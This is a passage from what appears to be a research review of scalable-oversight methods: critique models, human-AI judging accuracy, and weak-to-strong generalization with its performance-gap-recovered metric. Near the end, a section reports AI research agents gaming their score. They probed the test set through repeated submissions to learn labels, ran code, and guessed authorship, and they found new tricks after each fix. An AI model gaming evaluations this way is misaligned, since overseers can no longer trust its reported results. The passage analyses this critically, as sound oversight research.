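By this measure, the most effective help in Jain and colleagues' study was showing raters search results and quotations without a verdict. On the cases where the AI was unsure, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong. After the raters had gained practice and become more accurate on their own, the quotations no longer helped, and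 showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them worse overall.

Accurate models also make a_F hard to measure. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors per 1,000 questions. If a judge catches half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Researchers can add more questions that the model gets wrong, but judges who notice the frequent errors may trust it less than they would in ordinary use, so the experiment can overstate how vigilant they would be with a model that is almost always right.

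## What model-written critiques must add

A critic's job is to point out mistakes the judge would miss, so a good critique should raise a_F, the judge's accuracy when the model is wrong. Few critique studies measure a_F, and the outcomes they measure instead can support different conclusions.

| Outcome | What researchers measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | How many real flaws reviewers list, or whether they find a known one | False alarms on good work |
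| Preference | Which of two critiques people rate higher | Whether either critique leads to the right verdict |
| Verdict accuracy | How often the judge correctly accepts or rejects the work | Which flaws the judge noticed |
| Quality of the revised answer | How good the work is after a model rewrites it | Whether the critique caused the improvement |

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 programs, 40 with a bug and 60 without. Working alone, the reviewer finds 20 of the bugs and wrongly rejects 5 of the sound programs, so 20 + 55 = 75 verdicts are right. A critic then points out 10 more of the bugs but also reports some that don't exist, and the reviewer now rejects 20 sound programs. The reviewer has found 50% more bugs, but only 30 + 40 = 70 verdicts are right. If the experiment had used only the 40 buggy programs, accuracy would have risen from 50% to 75%, and the increase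 in wrongly rejected programs would not have been measured.

A false alarm also costs time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated code reviewer at OpenAI and give a formula for the value of showing someone a possible bug:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Then a comment is worth showing only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. They prefer the opposite trade-off for automated checks during training, since no person has to read the false alarms.

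### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked reviewers to list every flaw they could think of in a summary of one aspect of a text, with no time limit. Reviewers who also saw up to eight model-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. On summaries written by the model itself, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for reviewers without help, and they gave lower ratings.

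These results could mean that the critiques revealed real flaws or that reviewers accepted bad criticism. To find out which, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, so the critiques did reveal real problems.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. About the same share were valid with help (71%) as without (73%), but reviewers with help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Since all these summaries were flawed, the test can't show how often the extra invalid criticisms would have made someone reject a good summary.

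The headline result compares reviewers who had help with unaided reviewers, who are a fair baseline for whether critiques help people find flaws. The benefit was much less clear in an earlier experiment, where Saunders and colleagues asked reviewers to judge which of two answers was better and treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single reviewer significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance. However, five unaided people may all miss the same flaw, and a reviewer who noticed it thanks to a critique would then count as wrong.

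Reviewers also found more flaws when researchers gave them more critiques. In an earlier version of the experiment, they listed 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

### What a model can detect but not explain

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing three abilities on one scale:

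- Generating (G) is the average quality of the model's answers.
- Discriminating (D) is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critiquing (C) is the quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

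If D is higher than G, the model can recognise some of its own bad answers. If C is higher than G, its critiques help a person choose between its answers. D − C measures how much the model can detect but not explain in a way a person can use.

On summaries, D was higher than C, and both were higher than G. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between D and C did not shrink with model size. Showing the person eight critiques per answer instead of one helped, but the result still seemed to fall short of D. The model's own yes-or-no judgement is therefore a harder baseline for critiques to beat than an unaided person. In a separate test with pairs of honest and misleading summaries, choosing by that judgement also identified the honest summary more often than choosing by a score based on the model's critiques.

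The difference between D and C may include more than flaws the model knows about and fails to mention. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model could recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is poor without finding a flaw. D was higher than C on logic puzzles, but C was higher on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. On those tasks, a program with access to the right answers checked the critiques, which gave C an advantage.

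### Bugs that people planted and bugs that people found

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI moved from summaries to code, using RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT. They tested it on two kinds of bugs. Contractors inserted the first kind into ChatGPT's code, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second kind were natural bugs that contractors had found in ChatGPT's code during ordinary rating work.

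The natural bugs favour people, since a person had already caught every one of them. The inserted bugs favour CriticGPT because they were harder for people to find and resembled most of its training data.

The human baseline was reviews written by contractors, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did, and other contractors preferred model-written reviews more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews only 63% of the time. Preference is also a less reliable measure than bugs caught, because contractors often disagreed about which review was better but mostly agreed on whether a review mentioned a particular bug.

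McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's review as a draft they could edit. On natural bugs, these teams' reviews won 60% of comparisons with reviews by unaided people. CriticGPT's own reviews had won 63%, so by this measure the person added nothing to the critic. Teams were also no more likely than CriticGPT to cover all the serious problems.

The person on each team helped by removing false alarms. Unaided people invented far fewer problems and made far fewer trivial complaints than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, and the teams fell in between. When the researchers made CriticGPT's reviews longer, the reviews caught more bugs but contained more false claims. Teams struck a better balance between catching bugs and avoiding false claims than CriticGPT did at any length. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training. Since all the code in these tests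 had a known bug, the tests also don't show how often a review would convince someone that sound code was faulty.

In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

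But the critic helped choose the answers behind the 24% figure. If it had flagged a quarter of all answers, including the 6% that a second person would have rated poorly anyway, then 6 / 25 = 24% of the flagged answers would have received low ratings even without the critique. The result is good evidence that a critic can direct reviewers to answers worth a second look. To show that reading the critique also improves the review, researchers would have to give some reviewers the flagged answers without the critique.

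### When verdict accuracy was the measure

McAleese and colleagues measured how accurately contractors judged solutions to difficult programming-competition problems. They saw one solution that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy.

This does not contradict the results on inserted bugs. The researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, then used one critique of each solution from an early version of the critic. They suspect the critic could not spot such subtle bugs with so little computation. Still, this test was the closest to the judge's actual task, and it showed no clear benefit.

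### The same compute without a critic

The strong model can also use critiques to revise its answer. This takes more compute than a first attempt because a model has to write the critique and the strong model has to answer again. As with debate, a fair baseline gives the strong model the same compute, which it could use to try again, vote over several attempts or check its own work. Otherwise the gain may come from the second attempt and not from the critique. Extra model calls don't always help, and Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave judges most of the benefit of a full debate.

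Saunders and colleagues made this comparison in 2022. Their largest model did better when it revised a summary using the best of eight critiques than when it revised the summary once with no critique, but the first method had a much larger budget. When each method had eight attempts, revising with a critique was about as good as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best. Revising the original summary eight times without critiques and keeping the best revision seemed to work better than either, although the results were noisy.

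Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested critics weaker than the model they helped. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers used difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They counted a question as solved if any of the strong model's final answers was right, and compared equal numbers of revised and unrevised answers.

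Each revised answer requires the strong model to write two answers, so the table also shows how it did with twice as many unrevised attempts. The figures are percentages of questions solved.

| Strong model's attempts | Science | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unrevised | 50.5 | 61.6 | 71.7 |
| 2, unrevised | 62.1 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
| 1, revised after a weak critique | 52.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
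| 8, unrevised | 81.3 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
| 16, unrevised | 83.8 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| 8, revised after weak critiques | 86.4 | 88.1 | 85.0 |

The critic helps on all three tasks when the number of final answers is equal, though on mathematics the gain for a single answer is only two problems. When revised answers are compared with twice as many unrevised attempts, the critic still clearly helps with instructions but does worse on mathematics. On science, it does worse with one revised answer and better with eight. Comparing against twice as many attempts is somewhat unfair to the critic, because two attempts have two chances to be right and a revised answer has only one. A fairer test would give each method the same compute and ask for a single final answer.

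Jin and colleagues also tested whether critique quality mattered. For each question, they looked for a critique that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and reused it for all 16 attempts. On science questions, these harmful critiques removed the whole benefit of critiquing. The strong model solved 83.3% of questions with them, 90.4% with the ordinary critiques and 83.8% with none. On instructions, however, it solved 88.0% with the harmful critiques, 90.8% with the ordinary ones and 77.8% with none.

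Most of the gain on instructions therefore remained even when the critique was bad. The strong model may mainly have benefited from looking at the instructions again, which it could do without a critic. Jin and colleagues did not ask it to revise with no critique or with its own, which would have tested this. The science result is better evidence that a critique's content matters, but reusing one critique also makes the 16 revised answers more alike, and so less likely to include a right one. Reusing even a randomly chosen critique lowered the score from 90.4% to 87.4%.

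They then trained the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. Its average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but ended at 39.3%. They kept only critiques that were followed by a correct revised answer, so the answer key provided part of the supervision.

### Does the content of a critique matter?

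Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, ran more thorough controls on a different use of critiques, in which a model reads criticism of other models' answers to other questions rather than criticism of its own answer. They had small models answer about 15,000 mathematics questions and collected the wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, labelled the type of mistake in each and wrote a critique. When a large model from the same family as one of the small models answered a new question, its prompt included up to five of these wrong answers with their critiques, chosen to illustrate mistakes common in that family.

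The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B with different material in the prompt. MATH is a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

| Material in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct worked examples | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Correct examples retrieved for the question | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| Small models' wrong answers, without critiques | 94.3% | 81.0% |
| Generic critiques, not matched to types of mistake | 94.4% | 81.4% |
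| Critiques chosen with shuffled mistake labels | 94.5% | 81.6% |
| Critiques matched to common mistakes | 95.4% | 84.0% |

Shuffling the labels keeps the critiques but breaks the link between each critique and the type of mistake it is meant to address. The gain on MATH then falls from 3.5 points to 1.1, so about two thirds of it seems to depend on choosing relevant critiques. The generic critiques also came from GPT-4o-mini and did little better than worked examples, so that model's general advice does not explain the gain. These controls test whether a critique is relevant, but not whether the large model would detect a false one.

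Wu and colleagues also report gains on smaller competition sets, but the AIME figures are hard to interpret. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one run with a single fixed answer per problem can only score a multiple of 3.3%, and the reported 24.6% for 2025 is not a multiple of that. MATH is a better guide because it has 5,000 test problems.

They did compare their method with retrying and self-checking, and counted the tokens each method used per question on MATH.

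| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one attempt | 80.5% | 3,788 |
| Majority vote over three attempts | 81.6% | 4,409 |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 83.2% | 5,059 |
| Majority vote over seven attempts | 81.0% | 5,689 |
| Model criticises and revises its own answer | 82.5% | 7,891 |
| Critiques matched to common mistakes, one attempt | 84.0% | 3,928 |

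The matched critiques did best and used fewer tokens than any of the methods with several attempts. They beat worked examples by 3.5 points, but the best majority vote by only 0.8. Wu and colleagues report that the 0.8-point lead is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but their test accounts only for the choice of questions, not for chance differences between repeated runs of the vote. Accuracy dropped by 2.2 points when the vote went from five attempts to seven, although more votes usually help or make little difference. If that drop is due to chance, a lead of 0.8 points could be too.

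The token counts also leave out the compute used to collect the mistakes. Three small models each answered the 15,000 questions five times, for about 225,000 answers, and GPT-4o-mini then criticised the wrong ones. Someone who reuses the collection for many questions can spread that compute across them, but for a few hundred questions, letting the large model vote would take much less compute.

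## Recovering the gap in weak-to-strong training

Critique and debate aim to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong training leaves the verdicts as they are, mistakes included, and relies on the strong model to do better than the labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues measure success by performance gap recovered (PGR). Let W be the weak supervisor's accuracy, S the accuracy of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, and C the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. The model that scores S is the student, and C is the ceiling. Then

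PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

The fraction of the gap recovered is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor exactly, errors included, and 1 for a student that does as well as it would have if every label had been correct. Researchers can use the same fraction for a model trained through debate.

In one of Burns and colleagues' smaller experiments, an old image classifier called AlexNet labelled pictures for two newer models. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model classified correctly.

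| Strong model | AlexNet (W) | Student (S) | Ceiling (C) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5% |

For the second model, the calculation is

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%.

The ViT student is the more accurate of the two, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. PGR measures how much of a particular model's potential the training brought out, so we can't use it to judge which student is better at the task.

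### The founding study

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to a factor of about ten million. They used three kinds of task. The first was judging whether answers were right, half of which were, on questions adapted from 22 language datasets. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, which is the job of the reward model in RLHF.

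| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Change that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% across some small gaps | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor |
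| Preferences | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added about 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the results were worst on predicting human preferences, the task closest to how developers supervise chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

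The confidence loss changes what the student learns to predict. With plain fine-tuning, the target for each question is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, it is

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, while the student leans towards accepting it. With α at 0.75, the value it reached early in training for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards accepting an answer that its supervisor would reject.

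In each batch, the student's verdict was "right" for the half of the answers it rated highest. This suited datasets in which half the answers were right. It also gave the student a fact about the task that its supervisor's labels might not have contained, although Burns and colleagues found that this balancing made little difference in most cases.

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for copying its supervisor's mistakes, so it isn't obvious why it works. It seems to work partly because small models' mistakes are hard for large models to copy. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did.

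To test how much their results depended on the supervisor's answers being hard to copy, Burns and colleagues added those answers to the text of the questions. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. This matters because a future model that has learned from human writing may be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would think, including their mistakes.

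### Repeating it with open models

The AI research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments on 25 datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It dropped four datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, so the denominator was less than 0.001 and PGR would have been meaningless. PGR was above zero on all of the other 21.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is largely consistent with Burns and colleagues, who also found little benefit for models of about this size. EleutherAI tried several other changes, such as having the student relabel its own training data or removing labels that conflicted with the student's internal representations, but none helped consistently. Its researchers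 suggest that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested the confidence loss on a larger student, Qwen-14B, with two supervisors. The table gives PGR in percent.

| Task | GPT-2 labels, plain | GPT-2 labels, confidence loss | Qwen-1.8B labels, plain | Qwen-1.8B labels, confidence loss |
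|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 46 | 61 | 45 | 59 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 4 | −11 | 18 | 33 |
| Everyday reasoning about a text (CosmosQA) | 21 | 27 | 21 | 21 |

On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, the confidence loss left the student 2.7 points less accurate than its supervisor. Reinforcing the student's own predictions helps only if they are better than the labels, and early in training on a hard task they may not be. The same method can therefore recover most of the gap on one task and make the student worse on another, and a developer without correct labels would not know which had happened.

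### Students that pass the ceiling

Some later papers report a PGR above 100%. This is possible because the ceiling is the score of one model after one round of training on correct labels, and other training may produce a better model.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B on the word problems in GSM8K. They first trained the large model only on questions for which the small model gave the same answer in most of its ten attempts. Then they had the large model answer the remaining questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data.

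The supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling 80.36%, a gap of only 5.56 points, so each point of accuracy moves PGR by 18 points. Plain training produced a student with 75.2% accuracy, a PGR of 7%. The two-stage method produced one with 81.5%, a PGR of 120.5%. The improvement over plain training is too large to be chance. But the student passed the ceiling by only about 15 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance, since the sampling error in its accuracy alone is about 1.1 points, or 20 points of PGR.

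Shi, Cheng and colleagues also found that seven of their 13 DeepSeek students had a PGR above 100% on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, but only three did on 5,000 problems. One student's PGR fell from 119.5% to 98.5% although its accuracy fell by just 1.2 points, because the supervisor's score also fell and the ceiling rose slightly. Their headline PGR of 126.8% was the best of ten combinations of settings on the shorter test, and the same student had a PGR of 107.2% on the longer one.

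If a few of these students did pass the ceiling, the most likely reason is that the ceiling was low. On GSM8K, the large model trained on reference answers was only 5.56 points better than a model about a ninth of its size. The small model's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, and its worked solutions may have been better training data than the reference answers.

The choice of ceiling makes an even bigger difference in Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*. They had Llama-2-7B attempt online shopping, science experiments and household chores in simulated environments, and trained Llama-2-13B on the best action sequences they could assemble from those attempts. They report results for two possible ceilings. One is Llama-2-13B trained to imitate expert demonstrations, which is closest to Burns and colleagues' definition.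 The other is the same model after further training to prefer the experts' actions to its own. PGR can be calculated from the average rewards they report.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Imitation ceiling | PGR | Higher ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 47.1 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 251% | 58.3 | 88% |
| Science | 41.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 137% | 56.9 | 108% |
| Household | 44.8 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 190% | 59.0 | 89% |

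The student also had the advantage of correct scores on the small model's attempts. Each environment scored the attempts by whether they achieved the goal, and Ye and colleagues used those scores to choose what the large model should learn. This is useful for training agents where success is easy to check, but it doesn't test learning from a judge who makes mistakes.

### Did the strong model already know the task?

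A more basic objection is that PGR uses the weak supervisor's accuracy as its zero point, but the strong model may have been more accurate than that before it saw any weak labels.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 85%, for a PGR of 60%. If the strong model would have scored 78% with nothing but a good prompt, the weak labels made it worse. Let Z be the strong model's accuracy without the weak labels. Measuring from there gives

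(S − Z) / (C − Z) = (75 − 78) / (85 − 78) = −43%.

The denominator has shrunk from 25 points to 7, so this version is even more sensitive to noise than the original. Reporting S − Z, which here is a loss of 3 points, is often clearer.

Burns and colleagues made some of these comparisons. On seven of the language tasks, they tried zero-shot prompting, which gives the model instructions but no examples, and few-shot prompting with five correctly labelled examples. Most models did poorly with both. But on many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples as with fine-tuning on a full set of correct labels, so it was fairly easy to draw out what they knew.

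When the labels for the five examples came from the weak supervisor, prompting the largest models matched or beat plain fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than this simple prompting baseline.

The chess results were less encouraging. The models had seen many games in pretraining and could already find good moves, but some students trained by very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model without that training. Nearly every PGR in the study was positive, so a student can apparently beat its supervisor while losing some of the ability it started with.

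In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. These models beat zero-shot prompting on puzzles overall. But on the hardest puzzles, which stand in for the problems where people would need a stronger model's help, they did no better or slightly worse.

### Training with random labels or none

A model that does badly with a simple prompt may still be able to do the task, because the prompt may just not have made clear what kind of answer to give. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this without any labels from people or weaker models. They first gave models examples with random labels. They then had the model label about a thousand questions itself, put its highest-confidence answers into the prompt as new examples, and repeated the process several times.

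The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns give macro-F1 (the average F1 score over all categories) with 16 examples in the prompt. The third gives accuracy on math word problems, where jumbled reasoning replaced random labels.

| Examples in the prompt | 17 classification tasks | Two tasks with 28 and 77 categories | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 21.4 | 53.5 |
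| Random labels or jumbled reasoning | 43.8 | 2.5 | 38.9 |
| Correct labels | 61.1 | 29.1 | 62.2 |
| The model's own most confident labels | 61.4 | 33.4 | 64.2 |

On the ordinary classification tasks, examples with random labels worked better than no examples, and with eight examples instead of 16 the difference was almost 10 points (50.3 against 40.7). Those labels contained no information about the right answers, so they can only have conveyed the format and the kind of question. A weak supervisor's labels also convey these, which may account for part of any gain over zero-shot prompting. On tasks with many categories or several steps of reasoning, random examples hurt performance.

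The model's own labels did slightly better than correct ones in all three columns. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because their method chose its examples by confidence, while the correctly labelled examples were mostly a random sample. If so, this is another case of a low ceiling. A second model, Mistral-7B, did worse with its own labels than with correct ones on word problems (49.0% against 53.4%).

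Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a more elaborate method and trained models on the result. It searches for a set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label after reading the other labelled examples. If the labels follow a single idea the model understands, such as whether the arithmetic is correct, each one is easy to guess from the rest. Labels would also be easy to guess if every example had the same one, so the score subtracts I(D), a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being labelled true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping the changes that raise the score.

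Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones, both on questions about common misconceptions and on checking solutions to maths problems. Zero-shot prompting was often no better than guessing on the same tasks, even with a carefully optimised prompt. A weak-to-strong student could therefore far outperform zero-shot prompting even if its supervisor's judgement contributed nothing.

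Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried a task that people do poorly, telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Their annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% without labels and did no better when trained on correct labels. They then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, with better scores for chat and safety and worse ones for mathematics and code.

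All these methods draw on what the model learned from human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this and describes label-free training as semi-supervised once pretraining is counted.

### What a weak supervisor can add

Unlike weak supervision, no-label methods cannot teach a model a preference that is unrelated to its existing idea of quality. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The right answer was always the poem that contained the word "sun". Without labels, the model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem did not favour mentions of the sun. A supervisor with poor judgement but the right preference could have supplied the labels it needed.

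Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most test datasets are too easy for these methods. In those datasets, no other feature stands out more than truth, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. No standard technique did reliably well on any of them, whether it used no labels or correct labels for easy questions only, and combining techniques helped only partly. The language tasks in the founding study also had balanced answers, so some of the results for weak supervision may be just as fragile.

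Burns and colleagues answer the complaint that the student already knew the task by saying that the aim was always to get it to use that knowledge. If a superhuman model could already tell safe code from dangerous code, getting it to honestly report which is which would solve most of the problem.

I find it hard to see how the method could work any other way, but the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If a prompt or a no-label method elicits the same knowledge, the weak labels are not what elicited it. Burns and colleagues partly anticipate this too. Today's models were trained on many human discussions of science, ethics and the other subjects in the tests, which probably makes them unusually easy to prompt. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human writing, so a prompt might not elicit it. On that view, zero-shot prompting is a harder baseline to beat now than it will be later.

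*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal standard that avoids some of this dispute. The method should converge on the correct behaviour as the amount of data grows, and neither the weak labels nor the original strong model should be enough on its own to achieve this. This resembles complementarity between a person and an AI.

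Under the paper's assumptions about how models represent tasks, training directly on weak labels fails the standard because some error remains however much data there is. Asking the strong model to correct the weak labels first also fails. The paper describes an idealised procedure that would succeed, but describes it as impractical for real language models. In the paper's test on GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not learn any mathematical reasoning from the weak models' answers.

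The image experiment does best in these comparisons. The newer models had never seen a category label, so no one could have prompted them for an answer, and AlexNet's labels supplied the missing names. The students still beat AlexNet by about 4 and 8 points. On language tasks, the confidence loss beats few-shot prompting for large models, but three quarters of its training target can come from the student's own predictions, so a method without labels might achieve much of the same gain. Some of the chess results across the widest gaps don't beat even zero-shot prompting. On preferences, there was little gain to explain.

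Lang and colleagues base a method on this objection. They train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, then use its own label when it probably does and an adjusted weak label otherwise. This method had the highest PGR in all six of their comparisons, between 15% and 71%. But the predictor needs correct answers from other datasets, so the weak supervisor is again not the only source of supervision.

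### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents had nearly closed the gap on one task, predicting which of two chat responses people preferred. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise PGR on this task, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about what to try, then came up with ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings on a forum.

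For comparison, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help its supervisor. The best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000.

Unsupervised elicitation did as well as training with correct labels on several of Wen, Ankner and colleagues' tasks, but in the human result here, a version of it recovered less than a quarter of the gap. Which baseline is hardest to beat depends on the models and the task.

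Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on the strong student model. In one that scored 0.93, the agent searched the student's internals, without using labels, for a signal that seemed to separate good responses from bad ones. It then gave more weight to weak labels that matched this signal, and adjusted the student to give the same verdict when the two responses swapped places. Another method, which scored 0.68, was much closer to ordinary weak supervision. It trained the student first on the labels its supervisor was surest of, then on all of them.

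The researchers applied two of the agents' best ideas to new tasks, changing only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the results.

| Method | Checking mathematics | Checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than before |

The second method depended on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate for code. Even the best method lost half its advantage on code, although its score of 0.47 was still about twice the human baseline.

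A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, raised accuracy on a test of chat preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, the trial used a method that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore shows that one good idea did not carry over to that setting, but not how the method that scored 0.97 would have performed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the main problem was how they extracted the large model's own preferences, since they tried only one simple way.

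### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR that didn't depend on the student learning from a weak supervisor. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. They also worked out which model had written each program and used that to guess whether it was correct. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, though, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

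One trick took advantage of the score itself. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. With W and C fixed, changing one prediction out of n changes PGR by

± 1 / (n × (C − W)).

With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 points, changing one answer moves the score by 0.005. An agent could change a single answer, see whether the score went up or down, and learn the correct label. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure about. They also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

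Limiting submissions would not have helped much unless the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, because the agents planned their submissions more carefully. A separate test set with harder questions would not have been enough either, since some of the tricks worked there too. The researchers used chat preferences for the main competition because that task was harder to game. Still, the agents chose their methods by repeatedly consulting the test score, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the winner would do on fresh questions of the same kind. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence.

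Running the programs gives the right answers, so it produces a high PGR even if the supervisor's labels are worthless. PGR is calculated from only three accuracies, which don't show where the student's ability came from. A person or agent optimising it will therefore tend to find whichever source of correct answers is easiest to reach. Reporting zero-shot and no-label baselines makes this visible. Repeating the winning method with shuffled weak labels would too, because a method that learns from its supervisor should then do much worse.

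The agents could progress so quickly because every idea was scored against known answers. Nobody will have those answers for the problems that weak-to-strong training is meant for, so a method has to succeed on other tasks first and then work on the new one without being tuned to it. EleutherAI draws a similar conclusion from its own mixed results. Even if a model generalises as its supervisors hoped, they can only find out by checking some of its answers against something more reliable than its training labels.

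## Rewarding true answers more than false ones

A developer could train a model on a judge's verdicts after a debate or a consultancy, instead of on the judge's unaided labels as in weak-to-strong training. The developer would want to know beforehand which answers those verdicts reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this directly instead of how often the judge is right.

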